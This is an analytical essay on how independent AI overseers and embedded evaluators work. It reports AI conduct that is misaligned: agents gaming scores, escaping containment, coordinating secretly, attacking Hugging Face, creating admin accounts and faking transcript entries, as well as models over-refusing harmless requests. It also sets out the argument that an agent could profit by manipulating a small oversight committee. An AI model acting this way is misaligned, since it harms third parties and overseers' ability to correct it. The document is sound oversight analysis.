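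Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It isn't sure which colour that is, so it has a reason to ask people. But their answers about colour won't lead it to give up on paperclips.

Suppose the agent in the example of the 100 proposals learnt its values by watching the designer and picked up her blind spot. It regards 90 of the proposals as good, but 30 of those are bad. By its own estimate, it would average 9 by carrying out all 90. An outsider who made no mistakes would allow only the 60 that are good, which the agent would score as an average of 6. So the more of the designer's mistakes the outsider catches, the more often the agent will think he is wrong.

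*Problem of fully updated deference* argues that a designer can't secure an agent's deference by keeping it permanently unsure of the right goal. The agent has a reason to defer only if it believes that people's behaviour reflects the right goal, and in that case it can learn the goal by watching them. If their behaviour tells it nothing about the goal, it has no reason to think they would choose better than it would.

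A defender of the approach can reply that an agent which has learnt the right goal should stop deferring, since a judge who is sometimes wrong would only get in its way. The problem would then be agents that have learnt the wrong goal, and designers should work on how agents learn. This seems right, but people who want to be able to correct an agent usually can't tell whether it has learnt the right goal, and the agent will be equally confident either way.

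An agent that regards its goal as settled may also try to influence its judges. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that even a real concern for human welfare might not prevent this, because only a few people can overrule the agent. If an agent looks after a town of 100,000 people and answers to a committee of five, misleading or manipulating the committee harms five people and hardly changes the town's total welfare. On Clark's simplifying assumptions, if capturing the committee would let the agent achieve even 1% more of its goal, the committee would need at least 1,000 members for the harm to them to outweigh the gain. Clark adds that the calculation changes if the agent expects its overseers to correct its mistakes, because it then has a reason to keep them effective.

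### Building deference in

An agent might also defer because its designer made deferring more important to it than anything else. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent separate scores for five things, in order of priority: waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing its task well. The agent adds up the scores, but those with higher priority have so much more weight that no success at the task can make up for failing at any of the other four.

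A simplified version shows how the weights work. Suppose the task score always lies between −10 and +10, so the agent can never gain more than 20 by acting without approval. It scores +1 for waiting and −1 for not waiting, a difference of 2. If its designer multiplies that score by anything above 10, waiting always wins. (Nayebi's full condition also allows for the scores for truthfulness and caution.)

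In this design, the agent waits whether or not it expects to learn something, so it waits even for a judge who makes mistakes or knows less than it does. Nayebi proves that this holds exactly in a single round of the off-switch game. For longer tasks, and for agents that have learnt the five scores imperfectly, he gives limits on how often the agent will fail. The proofs assume that the scores themselves are nearly right. They also don't cover an agent that an attacker has altered. Nayebi shows that no general procedure could determine whether such an agent will ever misbehave, though checking it over a limited number of steps is feasible.

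Waiting for approval doesn't guarantee a good result. Nayebi proves that an agent can be perfectly correctable and still do more harm than good. To show that his own design benefits people, he has to assume that shutting the agent down does no harm on average and that the overseer is vigilant, meaning, as Carey and Everitt define it, that she stops the agent whenever she expects its action to be worse than shutdown. If the hospital agent always waits, its decisions will be only as good as its judge's. With the original figures, they are worth 6 under a faultless judge, 3 under the designer, and −1 under an outsider who is wrong 70% of the time.

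An agent like this also makes its judge's work harder. Nayebi counts any action without approval as a failure, so a hospital agent that makes 1,000 decisions a month would send its overseer 1,000 requests. Mitchell and colleagues expect people to stop reading what they approve in such conditions. The hospital could have the overseer approve decisions in batches or let the agent handle routine cases alone, but then someone has to decide which cases are routine. If the designer decides, she may well count the ranking of disabled patients as routine.

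## What makes an overseer independent, and do present arrangements qualify?

If the hospital's designer decides which cases are routine, she can keep the disputed ones away from the ethics committee without putting pressure on any of its members. The committee had no part in the design and may disagree with her about years of life, but it can't object to decisions it never sees. To find out how independent an overseer is, we can ask five questions:

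1. Who pays? If the committee's budget comes from the designer, its members may worry about losing it after a critical report.
2. Who appoints and dismisses? A designer who picks the members can fill the committee with health economists from her old course.
3. Who controls the information? She can send the committee summaries of cases and keep the full records to herself.
4. Whose standards apply? If she asks the committee only whether the agent maximises years of life, it will have to answer that it does.
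5. Who may publish the findings or order a correction? She can leave a critical report unpublished, or publish it and change nothing.

Independence in one respect doesn't make up for dependence in another. A health ministry could pay the committee and appoint all its members, but that would achieve little if the members read only what the designer sent them. Too much distance from the designer can also weaken oversight. A committee that refuses to speak to her is hard for her to influence, but it may misunderstand the agent for a year.

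Engineers who check safety-critical software have a similar list in IEEE 1012, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that describes three kinds of independence. Technical independence means the checkers took no part in building the system and form their own understanding of the problem it should solve. Managerial independence means a separate organisation runs the checking, chooses what to test and how, and reports its findings without needing the developers' approval. Financial independence means somebody outside the development organisation controls the checkers' budget, so the developers can't stop an awkward test by cutting its funding.

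These three kinds of independence protect against the designer's influence through payment and most of its influence through appointments. They give less protection against a bad standard, because the checkers compare the software with its requirements and with what its users need. If the hospital's manager wrote the requirement to save years of life, a team independent in all three senses could still approve the ranking of disabled patients. IEEE 1012 also grades arrangements by their independence. In one of the weakest, which it calls "embedded", the developer's own staff check the software alongside the people who write it. AI companies now use the same word for outsiders who work inside the company.

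### Auditors whom the polluter didn't choose

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) changed who chose and paid the auditors, whereas the earlier experiment on financial auditors changed only whose side they imagined themselves on. The 2013 experiment took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where many industrial plants must have a private auditor measure their pollution. The state regulator certified the auditors, but each plant normally picked and paid its own.

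The researchers ran the experiment with the regulator for two years, on 473 plants, and put a random half of them under new rules:

- The plant got an auditor at random and had no say in the choice.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee.
- A separate technical team repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

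Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (the dust and soot in smoke). Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit, which suggests that auditors knew what number they needed. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The plants then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

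This is good evidence that how auditors are paid and appointed matters, because plants were chosen at random to come under the new rules. However, the changes were all introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much randomly assigning auditors would achieve without repeat measurements. A second team could repeat the measurements because everyone agreed what counted as pollution and how to measure it, but no instrument can measure whether an AI agent's goal is unjust. The fall in pollution probably also depended on the regulator, which could penalise or close a plant that an honest auditor had reported.

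### A regulator that relied on the manufacturer

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Each time, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a flight-control program called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had certified the plane. The FAA was a public body with its own safety rules and the legal power to ground the plane, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. Boeing paid these employees and, by then, also selected them.

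In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful during development, and the information about it was spread across documents in a way that made the change hard to recognize. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on its employees who acted for the FAA.

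*The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the transport committee of the US House of Representatives, examined Boeing employees' work on behalf of the regulator, the FAA. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, activated wrongly, and found the result catastrophic. Some of the employees acting for the FAA knew about this, but the committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of these employees who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also described FAA managers siding with Boeing against the FAA's own technical experts.

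The FAA delegated because no regulator can employ a specialist in every part of every aircraft, and Boeing's engineers knew the plane best. The main argument for letting designers judge their own AI agents is likewise that they know them best. Congress kept delegation afterwards, but a law of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the people a manufacturer selects to act on the agency's behalf, and forbids the manufacturer to interfere with them. In Gujarat, by contrast, the regulator's auditors worked for outside firms, but the plants could still choose auditors who would please them.

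### The assessors now inside AI companies

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic named the first evaluator on 18 September in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, leads the work. Six METR employees received similar access in October, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

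| | Accenture at Anthropic | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Anthropic | METR's own funders | METR takes no money from AI companies |
| Who appoints? | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI, which in many cases also approves each team member |
| Who controls the information? | Anthropic promised access comparable to an employee's | Anthropic gives roughly the access of its own risk assessment teams, with some exclusions | OpenAI, within a scope agreed with each assessor |
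| Whose standards apply? | Not yet settled | METR's own methods | The agreed scope sets the questions |
| Who may publish? | Rights more limited than METR's | METR, subject to redactions that it can dispute in public | Assessors, subject to redactions and other limits |
| Who may order a correction? | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI |

### Money and business ties

Anthropic pays Accenture directly because, it says, the work is urgent. In the long term it wants pooled or government sources to provide the money, which would resemble Gujarat's central fund. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years.

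They also do other business together. In December 2025, Anthropic announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, which helps large companies adopt Anthropic's models. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reported that Accenture would train 30,000 consultants for this work and had made a similar deal with OpenAI a few days earlier. If Accenture's evaluators report that a model is unsafe, its consultants will have a harder time selling that model. The same problem could arise with other AI developers, because Accenture plans to evaluate them too, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

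On the day Anthropic announced the arrangement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter setting minimum conditions for evaluators inside AI companies. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the letter says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, that evaluators should not have "other significant commercial business with them", and that no payment should depend on the findings. Accenture appears to fail the second condition. In its October update, Anthropic gave its own criteria for independence, including holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture can meet those criteria more easily, because a large firm can have a valuable client without depending on it.

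METR meets the letter's conditions more easily. It says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, and it reported about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, up from $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But NPR quotes a METR disclosure that working with unreleased models, and not having to pay for all the computing power it uses, "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR has also worked from a research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff, and some of the people on the project in question had close personal relationships with staff at AI companies. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of ties to Anthropic's investors and employees. METR disclosed many of these ties itself, so readers can take them into account, but the ties remain.

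CNBC (2026) quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, who worries less about the fee for one report than about what happens after an unfavourable one: "Is my business going to dry up?" A nonprofit that charges nothing has a similar worry, because it can't study unreleased models unless a company gives it access.

### Who chooses the assessors

Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own assessors, as the plants in Gujarat did under the old rules. Mother Jones reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research team. The engagements are also short. A team of six from Apollo Research will work there for four months. Transluce has six weeks, with a second assessment of about eight weeks planned for early 2027. Assessors who want to be invited back have a reason to soften criticism in their first report.

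The companies have not obviously picked people who will go easy on them. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, criticizes the terms but calls all four choices good. An AI company that wants to reassure the public gains little from an assessor nobody believes, whereas Gujarat's plants needed only a signature on a form. Assigning assessors at random would also be harder in AI, because so few groups can do the work. METR, one of the best known, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. A public body could still decide which qualified group assesses which company, and for how long.

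Goodfire is a less clear case. Its work may well be valuable, but it is closer to a consultant's than an overseer's, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. They will use its findings to make models safer, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. The Information, as cited by thezvi, reported that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down.

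### What the assessors can see and whom they can ask

Anthropic gives METR's team company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of its models. OpenAI gives its assessors access to saved copies of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the assessment. OpenAI says it wants the assessors to "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

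A fixed list of documents is least likely to reveal failures that nobody anticipated. A new employee would learn about these by reading colleagues' messages or asking somebody at lunch what worries them, but OpenAI limits both for outside overseers. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack.

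OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. These are reasonable points about a first attempt, and a company needs to know where its secrets are going. But when assessors ask OpenAI for access to someone, OpenAI also learns who has something to say. This seems to matter, because more than a quarter of the employees who answered Boeing's survey feared the consequences of reporting pressure.

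Apollo Research also can't publish what staff tell it in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions. The rule protects the company against gossip, but it also means that if an employee remarks that nobody reads the monitoring alerts, Apollo can investigate the claim but may not be able to publish it.

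OpenAI gave its employees a reason to be careful in October 2026, when it dismissed three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had worked closely on METR's report about the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told CNBC that the three had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to third parties. OpenAI disputed this description and said it was completing contracts with assessors and remained committed to working with independent safety groups.

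The two accounts may be compatible. Somebody can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something, which raises the question of whether the rule is too strict. Outsiders can't judge that without knowing what the three shared. Whoever is right, other employees who now think of talking to an evaluator will remember that three people lost their jobs in a dispute over confidential information.

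Time also limits what assessors can see. NPR reports that OpenAI and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed on five business days for evaluating GPT-6 Astra before its release. SecureBio received four, and had already narrowed its assessment. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation groups have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. We know about the shortfall because evaluators who follow AEF-1 are expected to disclose the conditions they worked under.

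### Whose idea of a flaw

OpenAI and each assessor have agreed on a starting scope for the four assessments. Apollo Research will examine four claims: that training didn't encourage a model to subvert its developer, that strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding its successes. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than the survey METR had proposed in October.

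OpenAI had already publicly set out four areas and seven principles that it wanted outside assessors to work to (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). One of the principles gives the company time to fix problems before publication. Assessors are free to argue for other questions. However, thezvi points out that none of the four assessments will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he regards as the main job of an embedded evaluator. A company that had broken such a commitment would have little reason to suggest that test.

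It's hard to blame the companies alone for this, because no agreed standard exists. Cotra argues that talk of auditing and verifying puts "the cart before the horse", because companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor could show to be true or false. A financial auditor can look up the accounting rules, but an AI assessor often has to invent a method and then persuade the company that it is fair.

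Most of these assessments also look for flaws in execution, so an agent that faithfully carries out a bad intention would pass them. Starting with these flaws is sensible because an agent that deceives its own developer may be the more urgent danger. Some stated aims are broader. CNBC describes Accenture as assessing whether Anthropic's models will behave in line with human values, and the companies' accord with the White House also mentions human values, but neither specifies whose. At the hospital, the designer would say, correctly, that saving as many years of life as possible is a human value.

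### Who can publish, and who can order a repair

Anthropic plans three levels of access for evaluators. Those at the first level make narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level, reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons. Evaluators at the second level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public. METR is at the third level, with access like an employee's and similar rights to publish. Reuters reports that Anthropic's other partnerships are at an early stage and have more limited access. These seem to include Accenture's, although Anthropic's September announcement had promised embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's.

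These terms took negotiation. Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what outsiders could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets, and that Anthropic later became more open. Anthropic had more influence over an earlier METR summary, on Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Guide notes that METR did the work unpaid, that Anthropic could review and edit the text, and that METR approved the final version.

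The first report under the new terms came out on 5 November. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose the removals, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult even to describe without revealing what had been removed. Readers can therefore see roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR's judgement of the missing evidence, so it matters whether METR is independent.

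OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research are similar in some ways. The company can ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but can't ask for one merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce has less freedom and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The attack on Hugging Face showed that these may be the models the public most needs to hear about.

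None of these assessors can stop a model, retrain it or oblige the company to do so. Anthropic says that it remains responsible for the safety of its models, and that evaluators make its accountability easier to verify. The assessors' lack of power has an advantage, since everyone who wanted a launch to go ahead would put pressure on an assessor who could halt it. But if a company reads a critical report and carries on, the assessor can only complain. Unlike the FAA, which lacked the knowledge to use its power to refuse, METR may have the knowledge, at least at Anthropic, but it has no power to refuse.

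### What the law adds

The closest thing to a shared rule in the United States is the accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". President Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but it is voluntary, so a company that chose a friendly evaluator, or none, would break its promise but not the law. OpenAI says its four assessments support its commitments under the accord.

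Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms" to evaluators, and that only a legal duty to submit to outside evaluation would change this. Illinois has imposed such a duty in SB 315. California has instead passed two bills, which CNBC reports Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, which would test whether AI companies meet safety criteria, and AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in Congress in July, would also provide for independent verification organisations.

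The idea comes from Fathom, a policy nonprofit that helped to draft the federal bill. The government would license the verifiers. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, says that without government oversight the verifiers could come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". He is right about the danger, but a licence may not remove it. Gujarat's regulator had certified the auditors who reported that only 7% of plants were over the limit. Audits there improved because the plants no longer chose or paid their auditors, and the auditors' work was checked. A licensing scheme that lets an AI company choose and pay its verifier would keep the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the California bills, which shows that they find the bills acceptable, but not how much the bills will restrain anyone.

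California is also suing OpenAI. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A court is independent of the company in ways that no hired assessor can be: the public pays for it, OpenAI doesn't appoint the judge, and it can make both sides produce evidence. But it acts after the harm, and it can only apply existing law.

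The EU's AI Act relies on both designers and outside assessors. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, such as hiring or deciding who qualifies for public benefits, the provider will assess its own system against the Act's requirements. For some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, a provider that has fully applied the official technical standards may either assess the system itself or use an outside assessor, called a notified body. Otherwise, it must use a notified body. The Act requires notified bodies to be independent of the provider, but the provider normally chooses one and pays its fees. The hospital's agent might count as an emergency triage system, which is on the list. Its designer would then assess it herself, unless medical device law also applied and required an outside assessor.

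General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, come under separate rules. The Act doesn't require their developers to hire outside evaluators, but the European Commission can evaluate a model itself. It can do so if the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can appoint independent experts, demand access to the model and its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. It can also require the developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

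On paper, this arrangement does best on all five questions, because the developer doesn't pay the Commission, choose its experts, decide what they may see, write the law or hold back the order. The Commission still has to find independent experts who understand these models, and it would need to know enough to ask for the right records. Its power also covers only some flaws. An unfair ranking of disabled patients in one hospital is unlikely to count as a risk to the whole EU, so somebody would have to notice the pattern and the patients would have to rely on discrimination law.

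## What have outside assessors of AI agents found?

An independent overseer is useful if it finds flaws that the designer missed or gets the designer to correct known ones. Outsiders have published enough assessments of AI agents for us to check how often each happens. For each assessment, we can ask what the outsider found, whether the designer already knew, and what the designer corrected as a result.

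### Two rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. Each company relaxed some of its external filters so that the tests would show how the models themselves behaved. They published the results on the same day in August.

In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) tested four OpenAI models for Anthropic, mainly with an AI auditor. They gave the auditor, a version of Claude, 250 short descriptions of situations to explore. It played the users, invented files and companies to make the situations realistic, and produced thousands of long conversations. Claude then scored the conversations, and the researchers read some of them.

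OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better overall. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help with clearly harmful requests, and a direct request was usually enough. Every model except o3 had some problem with flattering its users. Even o3 went along with a simulated cancer patient whose suspicions about a drip bag grew into a conspiracy theory involving organised crime.

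OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both models were good at keeping to their original instructions when a user tried to override them, but they were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training. Without web access, they refused to answer up to 70% of factual questions. In a test about real people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made up more answers.

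OpenAI thought that refusing so often limited the usefulness of Anthropic's models, though someone more worried about false answers might have wanted them to do so. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 was the most prone to refusing harmless requests, such as routine security work, though it refused in only about 4% of conversations. Each company therefore found the other's models too cautious about something. This is the closest any of these cases comes to a dispute about a flaw in a model's values, and it took a judge with different priorities to raise it.

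The tests mostly confirmed what the designers already knew. OpenAI wrote that the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. It also valued the tests of behaviour it had paid less attention to, such as models reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. OpenAI then said that GPT-5, launched in early August, flattered users less and resisted misuse better, and Anthropic reported progress on the same two problems in Claude Opus 4.1. Neither company credited these improvements to its rival's tests, and GPT-5 came out so soon after the testing that most of the work on it had probably been done beforehand.

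A rival has the skill to judge a model and a commercial reason to find fault with it. But Anthropic and OpenAI were judging each other's models, which gave both a reason to be polite, and they exchanged results before publishing. They also lacked experience with each other's models. Anthropic used software built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with the software's tools in about 6% of conversations. Anthropic had to leave out o3-pro, which didn't work with the software, and any test that required reading a model's private reasoning. OpenAI had developed most of its scheming tests on its own smaller models, so the tests may have been worse at exposing Claude's weaknesses.

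Another risk was that Claude, as the judge, may have favored itself, even though it usually wasn't told which model it was scoring. Any such bias should have helped Claude, which makes the good result for o3 more believable and the poor results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 slightly less believable.

### A model that cheated on its test

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model has a time horizon of two hours if it completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person two hours. Sol often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden information about the expected answer, so the result depended on how METR scored the cheating.

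| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | About 11 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not regard any of these figures as robust. More data would narrow the intervals, but we would still have to choose which row to use. A customer who wants a working program should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about what the model could do against its owner's wishes may care more about the last row, since getting around restrictions is part of that worry.

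OpenAI already knew about the cheating. According to R&D World, OpenAI admitted in its published document about GPT-5.6 that the model sometimes cheated on tasks and fabricated research results. OpenAI had also told METR about incidents inside the company. METR added that it had caught Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. It also concluded, partly from test results that OpenAI supplied, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, so its evaluation gave OpenAI little reason to hold the model back.

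METR found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect cheating and was willing to report it, OpenAI would probably also detect worse tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A critic could object that this treats both good and bad behaviour as grounds for suspicion. METR's answer is that outsiders need deep access to a company's systems to tell whether a model has stopped misbehaving or is hiding it.

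OpenAI had already released a later model, GPT-6 Astra, when the UK's AI Security Institute reported its simulated attacks. It is unclear whether OpenAI had also noticed the tendency, but the finding came from a government body that doesn't need the company's business.

### Who noticed the attack on Hugging Face?

METR published its evaluation of Sol on 26 June. On the same day, OpenAI's agents took control of one of the company's internal systems during a test of their hacking skills. Two weeks later, agents in the same kind of test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report that gives the dates on which it might have realised something was wrong.

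| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the companies noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving one another notes on an internal system | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet without permission | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw some of the notes and forbidden internet use |
| 27 June | Scanned OpenAI's internal network | An alarm led OpenAI's staff to the hacking test, but they advised that it could continue |
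| 4–5 July | Overloaded the internal system until it failed | OpenAI found that someone had taken control of the system, and shut it down |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed the hacking tests |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 17 July | | OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alarm prompted OpenAI to investigate |
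| 20 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face, the victim, recognised the attack before OpenAI, the agents' designer, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to discover its own part in it. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had left behind and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI then learned Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had also found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation. The two companies identified the attacker by comparing their evidence.

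According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI overlooked or did not act on several earlier warnings. Its staff noticed a lot, but their main failure was in interpreting it. On 27 June they knew that the agents were using an internal system to exchange messages and get into other parts of the network, but they let the test continue. In early July, the leaders of incident response did not know how important the messages were. METR had been right that OpenAI's monitoring would detect bad behaviour, but this didn't ensure that anyone would stop it.

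In OpenAI's defence, these signs are easier to interpret now that we know what followed. In early July, the trouble could have looked like a weakness in one piece of software. OpenAI blocked the agents' way in and told the software's maker before it resumed testing. The company now accepts that some of the signs could have led it to respond earlier. An outsider who saw the same signs might have made the same mistake, but would at least have had no test to finish.

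The agents' behaviour was an execution flaw, because OpenAI wanted them to stay inside the test. Designers should be good at finding such flaws, so this case counts against the view that a designer's knowledge is enough. It also shows how much depends on the designer once somebody has recognised the problem. OpenAI ended the test, removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created, and by 25 July had stopped training and running the research model mainly responsible. Hugging Face could expel the agents from its own systems but could not switch them off.

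### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study how the agents had behaved. Three researchers spent six days at the company over three visits. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's. Their report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, according to Fortune (2026).

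The researchers found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to both reports, most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. Both reports also say that the agents attacked Hugging Face to do well on the test, which contained tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed.

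This agreement would be stronger evidence if the two investigations had been separate. The outsiders relied on records that OpenAI gave them, and OpenAI (2026) announced in July that their work would inform its own report.

The reports differ somewhat on why the agents chose Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents inferred that the site might hold material relevant to their tasks, including solutions. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they expected a check on how they had obtained them and looked for ways to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

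This difference affects what OpenAI should correct. Better barriers might be enough if agents only stray in search of answers, but if they also try to deceive whoever marks their work, OpenAI has to worry about every test result they produce. METR reports that the agents knew the attack was outside their assigned task and joined in anyway.

The researchers' understanding improved as they saw more transcripts. For their first two visits, OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of a break-in. They pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back to examine a broader set, bringing the total to about 1,300. Until the third visit, they thought a word that appeared throughout the messages meant a phase of a project, but it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

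Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so nobody could have read them all in six days. The researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although it was one of the models under investigation. It used about $400,000 worth of computing and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. One analysis missed a large amount of data, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets.

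Sol also tended to accept the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One of OpenAI's agents had used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made the change look innocent. Sol's summary didn't make the deception clear. When the researchers had another copy of Sol look again, it suggested that the first copy might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change. This looks very much like a shared blind spot. METR saw no sign that Sol was lying, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed.

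METR believes that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. It checked samples by hand, but often had to trust the analysis. An outside investigation is less independent when it relies on the designer's model to read the designer's records, though investigators may have little choice in incidents of this size.

The researchers couldn't establish whether the agents had tampered with the evidence. They estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, all of them small experiments that were easy to spot. They thought it unlikely that agents had altered the message records in any important way, but couldn't rule it out. They also couldn't question the main research model, which OpenAI had locked away.

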